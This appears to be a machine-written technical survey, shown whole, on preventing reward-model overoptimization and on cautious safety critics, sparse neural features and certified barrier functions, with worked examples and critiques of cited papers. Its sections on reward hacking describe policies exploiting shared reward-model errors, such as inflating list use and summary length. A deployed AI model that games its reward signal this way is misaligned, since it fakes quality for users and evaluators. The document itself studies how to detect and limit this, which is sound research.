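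Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

This does not necessarily contradict the obstacle example, even though all five members had trained on the same reversed labels. Random reversals are easier to average out than patterned mistakes, and the errors that remain may depend on the seed, in which case the members would disagree about them.

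In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. The reward models had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time.

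On a Reddit summarization task, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the original policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons. Those chosen by an ensemble won 87.3% when its members shared pretraining and 90% when they didn't. The larger model had trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, a separate language model, detected more overoptimization during reinforcement learning.

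Some errors survived even when the ensemble's members had different pretraining. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble's mean score, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became short and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

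Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all ensemble members shared these errors, but the evidence is less clear for lists. Policies trained against a single member reached roughly 50% lists for only three of the five members. Three members that favor lists can raise the mean score enough to reward them, so a more cautious way of combining scores might have limited their use. Summary length changed with every member, which is more consistent with a shared error.

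### An error that the scores cannot reveal

If five reward models all give a response a score of 5, its true quality might be 5. It might also be 1, with every model wrong by 4. Afrin and Shihab prove that this ambiguity is general. Write each member's score as

$$R_j=q+b_j+e_j$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b_j$ is a constant offset for the prompt and $e_j$ is an error that varies between responses. Now add any amount $h$ to the quality of a response and subtract it from every member's error. Every score stays the same, and so does every measure of disagreement. No calculation that uses only the scores can therefore measure the common error. A developer needs outside evidence or an extra assumption about how the errors arise.

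They also limit how much damage a search can do. If the system generates $K$ responses and picks the one with the highest average score, that score exceeds the true quality on average by at most

$$\bar b+\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average offset and $v$ measures the spread of the average error. For normally distributed errors, $v$ is $\sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$. With $\sigma=1$, no offset and 32 responses, the limit is 1.18 for five independent members and 2.17 for five with a correlation of 0.6. Generating 1,000 responses raises both figures by about 41%. The picked response can also be worse than the best available one, on average by at most twice the square-root term.

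The proof requires large errors to be about as rare as under a normal distribution, and the variance alone does not show that they are. In the earlier example of invented citations, 1% of responses had an error of 7 and the rest had none. The variance of this error is 0.49, so the formula gives a limit of about 2.7 for 1,000 responses, but the true excess is almost 7.

Another version of the bound covers searches that adapt to earlier scores, but it requires the errors to stay equally well behaved conditional on the search's full history. Training a policy against the ensemble can violate this condition.

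#### Measuring common error from outside

A developer can estimate the error that ensemble members share by comparing their scores with those of a separate judge. But noise in the judge's scores looks the same as shared error. If the judge overrates a response by 1, every member appears to underrate it by 1.

Afrin and Shihab's solution uses two outside judges. They calculate each member's error against each judge separately, then measure how the two sets of errors vary together. The judges' mistakes cancel out if they are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors. This worked in a simulation with known errors. With real models, the two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and -0.21 on open-ended prompts, so it is doubtful that both measured the same quality.

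#### Two audits

Afrin and Shihab audited four reward models from three model families, using responses from two small language models. The four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent members, which implies an average error correlation of about 0.56. With 32 candidates per prompt, using four reward models instead of one reduced the excess in the chosen response's score from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality gap between the chosen response and the best candidate shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. A single outside judge supplied the "true" quality, and by Afrin and Shihab's own argument, noise in its ratings may have made the estimate of 1.5 too low.

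The other audit avoids this difficulty by using maths problems with known answers. Five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, 44 of which had at least one correct answer. The plain mean chose a correct answer for 12 problems, the best single reward model for 9, and the minimum and the variance penalty for 13 each. None of the five alternatives was reliably better or worse than the mean, but the full ensemble beat the average single member by 2.8 percentage points.

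The small language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so there were few correct answers to find. The result is therefore weak evidence that the rules perform equally well in general. Afrin and Shihab also tried to use 80 pairs of answers to certify a limit on the error, but the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Cautious cost critics

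A common way to counter selection bias is to use the higher of two safety critics' estimates. In the earlier example with five equally dangerous actions, this reduces the average shortfall from 0.116 to 0.038 if the two critics' errors are independent. If their errors for the same action have a correlation of 0.75, the shortfall is still about 0.083. This fits the partial improvement that Gao and colleagues saw when they tried two critics alongside MICE.

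*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) uses the maximum of four critics' estimates of an action's future cost. The agent adapts to a new task from the record of its earlier attempts, while its parameters stay fixed. If a candidate action's estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget by $x$, a shield multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-x}$. Suppose the budget is 2 and the critics output 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.0. The mean of 1.9 would leave the weight unchanged, but the maximum of 3.0 reduces it to 37% of its original value.

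Kwon and colleagues checked whether the critics were consistent. An action's estimate should be at least the immediate cost plus the lowest discounted estimate among the next candidate actions. The table shows how often this held and the average shortfall, for both the mean and the maximum of the four critics. The shortfall's units differ between tasks.

| Task | Check passed: mean | Check passed: maximum | Shortfall: mean | Shortfall: maximum |
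|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169.0 | 67.19 |
| Point | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.089 | 0.719 |

Taking the maximum of the critics' estimates did better on three tasks and worse on two. It can do worse because it also raises the estimates for the next step, which the current estimate has to cover. The check compares the critics with their own later predictions, so passing it does not show that the estimates match the true cost.

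The shield generally improved the balance of reward and cost. On the Ant task, adding the shield to the base agent cut average cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised return from 248 to 324. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, cost fell by 81%, but return also fell by 39%. Predictions of the next internal state were least accurate on this task, and Kwon and colleagues suggest that this made the shield too cautious. They did not compare the full shield with one that used the mean, so it is unclear how much the maximum itself reduced return.

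### Caution spreads too

Taking the maximum of several critics combines their false alarms. If each of five critics independently flags 2% of safe actions, at least one of them flags 9.6%. But a dangerous action gets through only if all five miss it. If each critic misses 10% of dangerous actions, all five miss one in 100,000 when their misses are independent, and 10% when they all miss the same ones.

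Bootstrapping passes the extra caution back to earlier states. Suppose a robot follows a corridor with only one possible action at each step, so there is no selection bias to correct. If taking the higher of two critics adds 0.056 to each training target and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimate 50 steps earlier is too high by about 2.2. The robot might avoid a safe corridor just because it is long.

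#### Raising the cost of untested actions

A single critic can be pessimistic too, if training raises its estimates for actions with little data. The critic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, by Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, has a training loss that raises the estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers the estimates for recorded actions. In a lookup table with a fixed target $y$, the result is

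$$\hat Q_c(s,a)=y+\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-1\Big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability of choosing the action, $\mu$ is the action's share of the recorded data and $\alpha$ is the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose the data contain actions A and B equally often, and the policy now chooses A 90% of the time. With $\alpha=0.1$, the estimate for A is 0.08 too high and the estimate for B is 0.08 too low. The average over the policy's choices is 0.064 too high, as intended. But the policy may have moved away from B because B is dangerous. If B's correct estimate is 0.35 and the system blocks actions above 0.30, the system allows B because its adjusted estimate is only 0.27. The distortion shrinks as the robot collects new data with its current policy, because $\mu$ moves closer to $\pi$.

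Constraints Penalized Q-learning, which Xu, Zhan and Zhu developed for learning from a fixed dataset, raises the cost of actions that differ from the recorded ones but has no term that lowers the cost of recorded actions. In a lookup table, it would therefore not directly change the cost of a recorded action. In a network with the kernel from the obstacle example, raising an unrecorded action's cost by 0.5 would also raise the cost of a recorded action one unit away by 0.30.

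Further training on the recorded action can correct this, but the correction spreads as it did in the obstacle example. If the untested action ends up with a cost of 1 and the tested one with its correct cost of 0, the estimate one unit beyond the tested action falls to -0.37, so caution about the untested action has made a third action look safer than it is.

Bootstrapping can distort a recorded action's estimate even when the network fits its target perfectly. If the policy's next action is untested and its estimated cost has been raised by 0.5, the recorded action's target rises by almost as much. Constraints Penalized Q-learning can also distort reward estimates this way, because it leaves future reward out of the target when the next action's estimated cost is above the limit. If the immediate reward is 1, the next action's value is 50 and the discount factor is 0.99, a small error that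 pushes the estimated cost over the limit reduces the reward target from 50.5 to 1.

These calculations follow from the training objectives, so they show how distortion can arise but not how large it is in a trained critic. Researchers could measure its size by comparing the critic's cost estimates for recorded actions with the costs in new simulated runs, at several strengths of the pessimism term.

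### Does a more cautious start lead to more reward hacking?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution early in training can make later overoptimization worse. By "pessimism" they mean the penalty in direct preference optimization for moving away from a reference model, not a cautious reward or cost estimate. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, with penalty strengths of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, then continued training each against the mean score of three reward models. Accuracy on maths problems served as the true measure. Their measure of damage adds up the periods when the learned score had grown more than accuracy, and it rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the penalty increased.

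Sahoo and colleagues propose that a stronger penalty makes the model's responses less varied, which concentrates them where the reward models are unreliable. The reward models did disagree more as the penalty increased, with their average spread rising from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09. But the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures their variety, stayed between 0.81 and 0.82. The responses also moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data. The paper's proof is meant to show that a stronger penalty lowers entropy, but its final derivative shows that entropy rises.

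The experiment also changed two things at once, because the penalty strength in the first stage set the strength of a similar penalty in the second. Three results in random order would rise steadily one time in six. The damage measure is also unstable because it divides accuracy by its starting value. For the weakest penalty, the gap between learned score and accuracy swung to about -3 million, possibly because the first measured accuracy was zero and the formula then divided by a tiny constant. The damage measure excludes negative gaps, so those swings do not affect it.

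## Limits on how far a judgement may reach

The members of an ensemble can share a mistake because each extends the same wrong label to similar inputs. A more direct remedy is to limit how far a label extends. Developers can build networks that use mostly different parameters for distant inputs, prove that a judgement holds within some distance of a tested input, or keep the policy close to the signal's training data.

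### Features that respond to part of the input range

Tile coding, a long-established method in reinforcement learning, cuts the input range into intervals called tiles and gives each tile its own weight. It usually uses several sets of tiles, each slightly shifted from the others, and the output is the sum of the weights of the tiles that contain the input.

Suppose the cost model in the obstacle example used four sets of one-metre tiles, each shifted by 25 cm from the last. Distances half a metre apart would share two of their four tiles, and distances a metre or more apart would share none. Fitting the false alarm at 3 m would then raise the output by 0.5 at 3.5 m and leave it unchanged at 4 m. With the bell-shaped kernel, the output rose by 0.88 at 3.5 m and 0.61 at 4 m. Fitting the correct label at 4 m would no longer require offsetting the false alarm's effect there, so the output would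 not drop below zero further out.

The number of tiles multiplies with each added variable, as the entries of a lookup table do, so researchers have looked for similar locality inside neural networks. In a sparse representation, only a few of the network's internal features are nonzero for any one input. Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents succeeded at classic control tasks when learning from sparse features but failed with an ordinary network's features. They attribute this to locality, which kept the values used for bootstrapping stable.

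#### A fuzzy tiling layer, step by step

Earlier methods had to train a network to become sparse, often before the agent started learning. In *Fuzzy Tiling Activations*, Pan, Banman and White (2019) designed a layer that is sparse by construction. Suppose the layer covers the range from 0 to 1 with four bins of width 0.25 and receives the number 0.3.

1. The layer measures the distance from 0.3 to each bin, which gives 0.05, 0, 0.2 and 0.45.
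2. A plain tiling layer would output 1 for the bin that contains 0.3 and 0 for the others: (0, 1, 0, 0). Training could not adjust the earlier layers through it, because a small change in the input would not change the output.
3. The fuzzy version also activates bins within a distance $\eta$, each with a value of 1 minus its distance. With $\eta=0.1$, the output is (0.95, 1, 0, 0).

An input of 0.45 gives (0, 1, 0.95, 0), and 0.7 gives (0, 0, 1, 0.95). The inner product of the vector for 0.3 with itself is 1.90, with the vector for 0.45 it is 1, and with the vector for 0.7 it is 0. If training adjusts only the weights after this layer, a correction at 0.3 changes the output about half as much at 0.45 as at 0.3, and not at all at 0.7.

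However many bins there are, at most $2\lfloor\eta/\delta\rfloor+3$ of them are active at once, where $\delta$ is the bin width. With 100 bins of width 0.05 and $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 7.

Pan and colleagues tested the layer on a slowly drifting stream of examples, where successive inputs were alike, as they are for a robot crossing a room. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how alike they were. An ordinary network began to get worse above 0.5, while the fuzzy tiling network got only slightly worse, and only above 0.9. The fuzzy tiling network also had a lower error on unrelated examples, but that advantage vanished when each update used 50 examples instead of one.

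In reinforcement learning, agents with the layer learned stable policies faster on most tasks. They did so without a target network, a slowly updated copy of the agent's network that many agents need to keep their bootstrapping targets steady.

#### Why sparse outputs are not enough

Training also changes the weights before a sparse layer, and those changes can still spread. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, show this with the tangent kernel of a network that has one hidden layer:

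$$K(x,z)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,g_i(z)+(x\cdot z+1)\sum_i u_i^2\,s_i(x)\,s_i(z)$$

Here $g_i$ is the output of neuron $i$, $s_i$ is its slope (how fast that output changes with the neuron's input), and $u_i$ is the weight on its output. Sparse outputs shrink the first sum, but the second can stay large unless the slopes are sparse too. The paper prints the second term as a product of two sums, with $u_i^2$ in one and the slopes in the other. This is wrong for more than one neuron but does not affect the conclusion.

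Fuzzy tiling has the same gap. The zero between 0.3 and 0.7 applies only to the weights after the layer. The layer's outputs have nonzero slopes at both inputs, so updating the earlier weights for one input can still affect the other.

Lan and colleagues therefore use neurons whose output and slope both fade away from a central region:

$$\text{Elephant}(v)=\frac{h}{1+|v/a|^d}$$

The name refers to the drawing in *The Little Prince* of a snake that has swallowed an elephant, because the function's graph has a similar outline. The settings $a$, $h$ and $d$ control its width, height and steepness. The table compares the function at $a=2$, $h=1$ and $d=4$ with two common choices.

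| Neuron's input | ReLU: output, slope | Tanh: output, slope | Elephant: output, slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 1 | 0.96, 0.07 | 0.50, -0.50 |
| 4 | 4, 1 | 1.00, 0.001 | 0.06, -0.06 |
| 6 | 6, 1 | 1.00, 0.00002 | 0.01, -0.01 |

A ReLU neuron affects both sums at every positive input. A tanh neuron's slope fades as its input moves away from zero, but its output does not. Of the three, only the elephant neuron drops out of both sums, because its slope and output both fade.

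The idea dates from *Elephant Neural Networks* (2023). In the 2025 experiments on simple control tasks and Atari games, agents with elephant neurons forgot less than ordinary agents when they could store very little past experience, and performed as well or better. They also learned better when they could store a lot.

#### Recent successors and a missing test

*Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025) reports that replacing one layer in each of an agent's networks with a layer that produces sparse features was effective. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) uses components that each respond to a limited part of the input range, on the grounds that nearby states have similar values when rewards and movements change gradually from one state to the next. The paper notes that this argument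 is much weaker when rewards are sparse, because values can then be flat over large regions and change sharply near a goal. A safety critic often has to learn the same kind of function, near zero almost everywhere and steep beside a hazard.

These studies measured prediction error or success at ordinary control tasks and games. None appears to have tested a safety critic, a multiplier network or a reward model. Adventure Seeker, the game in which a network forgot the danger at the edge of a hill, would be an easy place to start. Researchers could compare ordinary and elephant neurons there, with and without the separate store of danger examples.

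Such a test should also vary the network's initial cost estimate. When labels barely spread, states far from all the data keep that estimate. If it is 0, the system treats every unexplored state as safe. If it is 1, the robot may never leave its starting area.

### Certifying a radius around each sample

A barrier function gives every state a number that is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. To be valid, it must also guarantee that from every safe state the controller has some action that keeps the system safe. Engineers increasingly train neural networks to serve as barrier functions, but a network that meets these conditions at every sampled state could still violate them at states between the samples.

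A Lipschitz constant can extend a safety judgement to the unsampled states between samples, as it does in LoSBO. If a barrier function $b$ equals $m$ at a sampled state and has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, then $b$ cannot be negative within a radius of $m/L$ of that state. With $m=0.2$ and $L=4$, the radius is 0.05.

Covering a whole region this way takes many samples. Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, give the grid spacing for a radius $\epsilon$ in $n$ dimensions as $2\epsilon/\sqrt n$. The square root appears because the corners of a grid cell are its furthest points from the centre. For a cube with sides of length 1 and a radius of 0.05, the counts are:

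- in 2 dimensions, 15 points along each side, or 225 in total
- in 10 dimensions, 32 points along each side, or about $1.1\times10^{15}$ in total

Checking the ten-dimensional grid at a million points per second would take about 36 years. A better arrangement of points would not make the method practical, because a ball of radius 0.05 fills so little of a ten-dimensional cube that covering the cube takes at least four trillion balls. Halving the radius multiplies the number of grid points by about 4 in two dimensions and about 1,000 in ten.

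#### Fewer samples away from the boundary

Mulagaleti and Del Prete reduce the count by checking the interior of the safe set less densely than its edge. Their condition limits how much of its margin the system can lose in one step. They check at each sample that the margin shrinks by no more than a fraction $\alpha$, with $\delta$ to spare, and prove a looser limit, $\bar\alpha$, for every state in between. A sample with margin $b$ then covers a radius of

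$$\epsilon=\frac{\delta+(\bar\alpha-\alpha)\,b}{L_b\,(L_f+1-\bar\alpha)}$$

where $L_b$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of the barrier function and of the system's movement in one step. With the values from their two-dimensional example, the radius is about 0.003 near the boundary, where the margin is 0.0086, and about 0.06 where the margin is 1. A sample deep inside therefore covers roughly 300 times the area.

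Dividing the safe set into 32 bands reduced the number of samples needed for the check from 2.79 million to 274,000, and the check took 15 seconds on a laptop. It still needed many more samples than the 20,000 used to train the barrier function.

The certificate is only as reliable as the Lipschitz constants. For $L_f$, Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest comparing many pairs of states and taking the steepest change found. That estimate can be too low, which would make the radii too large. They acknowledge that the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

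#### Bounds over whole regions

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks regions instead of points. It divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output and gradient in each region. If the bounds prove that the condition holds, the region needs no further checks. If they prove a violation, the barrier function is invalid. Otherwise, the program splits the region along its longest edge and checks each part.

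The method verified six barrier functions for systems with two to four dimensions. Five took between 1.7 seconds and two and a half minutes each. The other, almost certainly the four-dimensional problem of balancing a pole on a cart, took 36 minutes and required three million regions. On two of the smaller problems, the method was over 300 times as fast as dReal, an established solver, and dReal ran out of time on two others. Most of the splitting again happened near the boundary. These results are a clear improvement for larger networks, but a walking robot needs far more than four dimensions.

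Both methods check a finished network against a known model of the system. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) instead build the guarantee into training, and need only recorded steps and a Lipschitz constant. Their barrier function interpolates linearly between sampled states, so checking the conditions at a triangle's corners, with a margin for the triangle's size, is enough to guarantee them everywhere inside it. They say this needs less dense data than covering the space with balls, and they demonstrate it on two-dimensional systems.

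A system that can check its situation as it moves may not need a certificate for the whole space. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) fly a 38-gram drone around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. During the flight, a neural network learns how disturbances such as wind affect the drone. The system takes a high percentile of the network's recent errors as an error bound, and 100 times per second it chooses a control that would be safe for any disturbance within that bound. This avoids the exponential work of certifying the whole space, but the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and under smoothness assumptions.

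All these certificates concern the barrier function and the system's movement. If the designer forgot to mark a hazard as unsafe, the robot could still drive into it even with a perfect certificate.

### Keeping the policy near the training data

For language models, Dai, Chen and colleagues limit the policy instead of the signal. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), penalizes unsupported tokens, and this prevented overoptimization in their experiments with proxy reward models.

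The support test uses the next-token probabilities that each proxy learned from its own training data. A network almost never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so Dai and colleagues count a token as supported if its probability is above 0.0001.

Reinforcement learning then estimates the value of each possible next token $a$ after the text $s$. BSPO changes the target for that estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases} r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } a \text{ is supported}\\[2pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

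The first line is the ordinary bootstrapping target. $Q_{\min}$ is a value below anything the reward model could produce.

Suppose a response can end in two ways, with a supported ending that scores 2 or an unsupported one that scores 9 because the reward model overrates it. Ordinary training would move toward the unsupported ending. BSPO replaces that ending's value with, say, -15.

The penalty also affects the text before the choice. If the policy picks the unsupported ending 10% of the time, the value of reaching the choice is $0.9\times2-0.1\times15=0.3$. Once the policy stops picking it, the value rises to 2, the correct figure for the supported ending. Dai and colleagues prove that, in general, supported tokens keep their ordinary values as long as the policy writes only supported tokens. Until then, bootstrapping can make harmless text look worse than it is.

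#### Results

BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three sizes of proxy reward model. It also did best when 15% of the proxy's training labels were wrong, although every method then did worse.

In a separate experiment, the reward model learned from a public preference dataset, and GPT-4o judged the responses. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
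|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The support test is a weaker guide to the proxy's accuracy than the first figures suggested. In the run described earlier, the proxy was 18 percentage points less accurate on unsupported responses than on supported ones. In two repeat runs, the gaps were 9 and 16 points.

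Thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.000001 worked well, but learning was slower at 0.001 and 0.0000001. A high threshold can reject legitimate rare words, such as the name of an uncommon drug, while a low one lets strange text through.

#### Average drift is a different limit

The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, called a KL penalty, limits average drift but does not mark any response as unsupported. A policy can therefore drift only slightly on average, with that drift concentrated on responses that the reward model cannot judge.

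If the reference model gives an overrated, unsupported response a probability of 1 in 10,000, raising it to 10% produces a KL divergence of about 0.6. If a good, well-supported response has a probability of 5%, raising it to 90% produces a divergence of about 2.4. The KL penalty is therefore about four times as large for the useful change as for the dangerous one.

Dai and colleagues tested several strengths of KL penalty. The penalized policies overoptimized while still fairly close to the reference model, whereas BSPO's gold score kept rising at greater distances. Dai and colleagues explain that the region around the reference model does not match the region where the reward model has data.

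However, it is hard to tell from this comparison how much of BSPO's advantage comes from the support test alone. BSPO's published pseudocode includes its own KL penalty, but the list of settings does not give the penalty's strength. The test with GPT-4o included no method that used only a KL penalty.

BSPO also doesn't correct errors inside the supported region. The proxy disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported pairs, and a preference for long answers in the training data would be fully supported. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model and that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response. A KL penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors in familiar text, so the two limits could work well together.

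### What a shorter reach costs

Strict locality requires more data near every danger. If a robot has six variables and each label covers a tenth of each variable's range, there are a million cells. If 1% of them are dangerous, the critic needs a label in each of those 10,000 cells, and some of those labels might come from accidents. A network that learned what the hazards have in common could work with far fewer labels.

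BSPO discourages even a better answer if its wording does not appear in the preference data. A certificate restricts a robot to the states it covers, so a loose bound or too few samples can likewise rule out safe routes.

The reach can vary from place to place. Both certification methods put most of their effort near the boundary, and a network could likewise use narrow features near a cliff and broad ones on open floor. Danger labels could also reach further than safety labels, as they do in MICE. But a designer has to know roughly where the boundaries are to do this. An undiscovered hatch in the middle of an open floor would be covered by the broadest features, so nearby safe labels could easily make it seem safe.

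### Which distance makes sense for text

A robot's designers can reasonably start with distances in metres and degrees. The distance between two texts can be measured in several ways, and each can put a harmful request close to a harmless one.

A certified radius measured in changed words is too small to be useful. Suppose a harm score runs from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. If replacing one word can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one, an accurate score must be able to change by nearly 1 per word. The Lipschitz constant is then about 1 and the margin is at most 0.5, so the certified radius is at most about half a word, which covers only the prompt itself.

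Distance in the network's internal representation can reflect meaning better, but it is unreliable in the cases that matter most, because models often represent harmless look-alikes much like harmful prompts. Contrastive training can separate the two groups, but only for the kinds of prompt it includes. Covering such a space with certified balls is also infeasible. For a cube with 1,000 dimensions, fewer than many language models use internally, the grid formula with a radius of 0.05 gives about $10^{2500}$ points.

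BSPO's test measures whether each token is plausible after the text before it. This catches odd formatting and gibberish, but a false medical claim in ordinary words can pass. Because the test evaluates tokens one at a time, a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, would count as supported throughout, although the probability of the whole response would be $10^{-600}$.

A developer could compare candidate distance measures by collecting pairs of prompts, asking people to label each prompt, and plotting how often the two labels agree as the distance grows. With a useful measure, the labels would almost always agree for close pairs, including look-alikes. The developer could then train the signal on one prompt in each pair and measure how much its output changes on the other. If the output still changes substantially at distances where the labels no longer agree, the signal's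 judgements reach too far.
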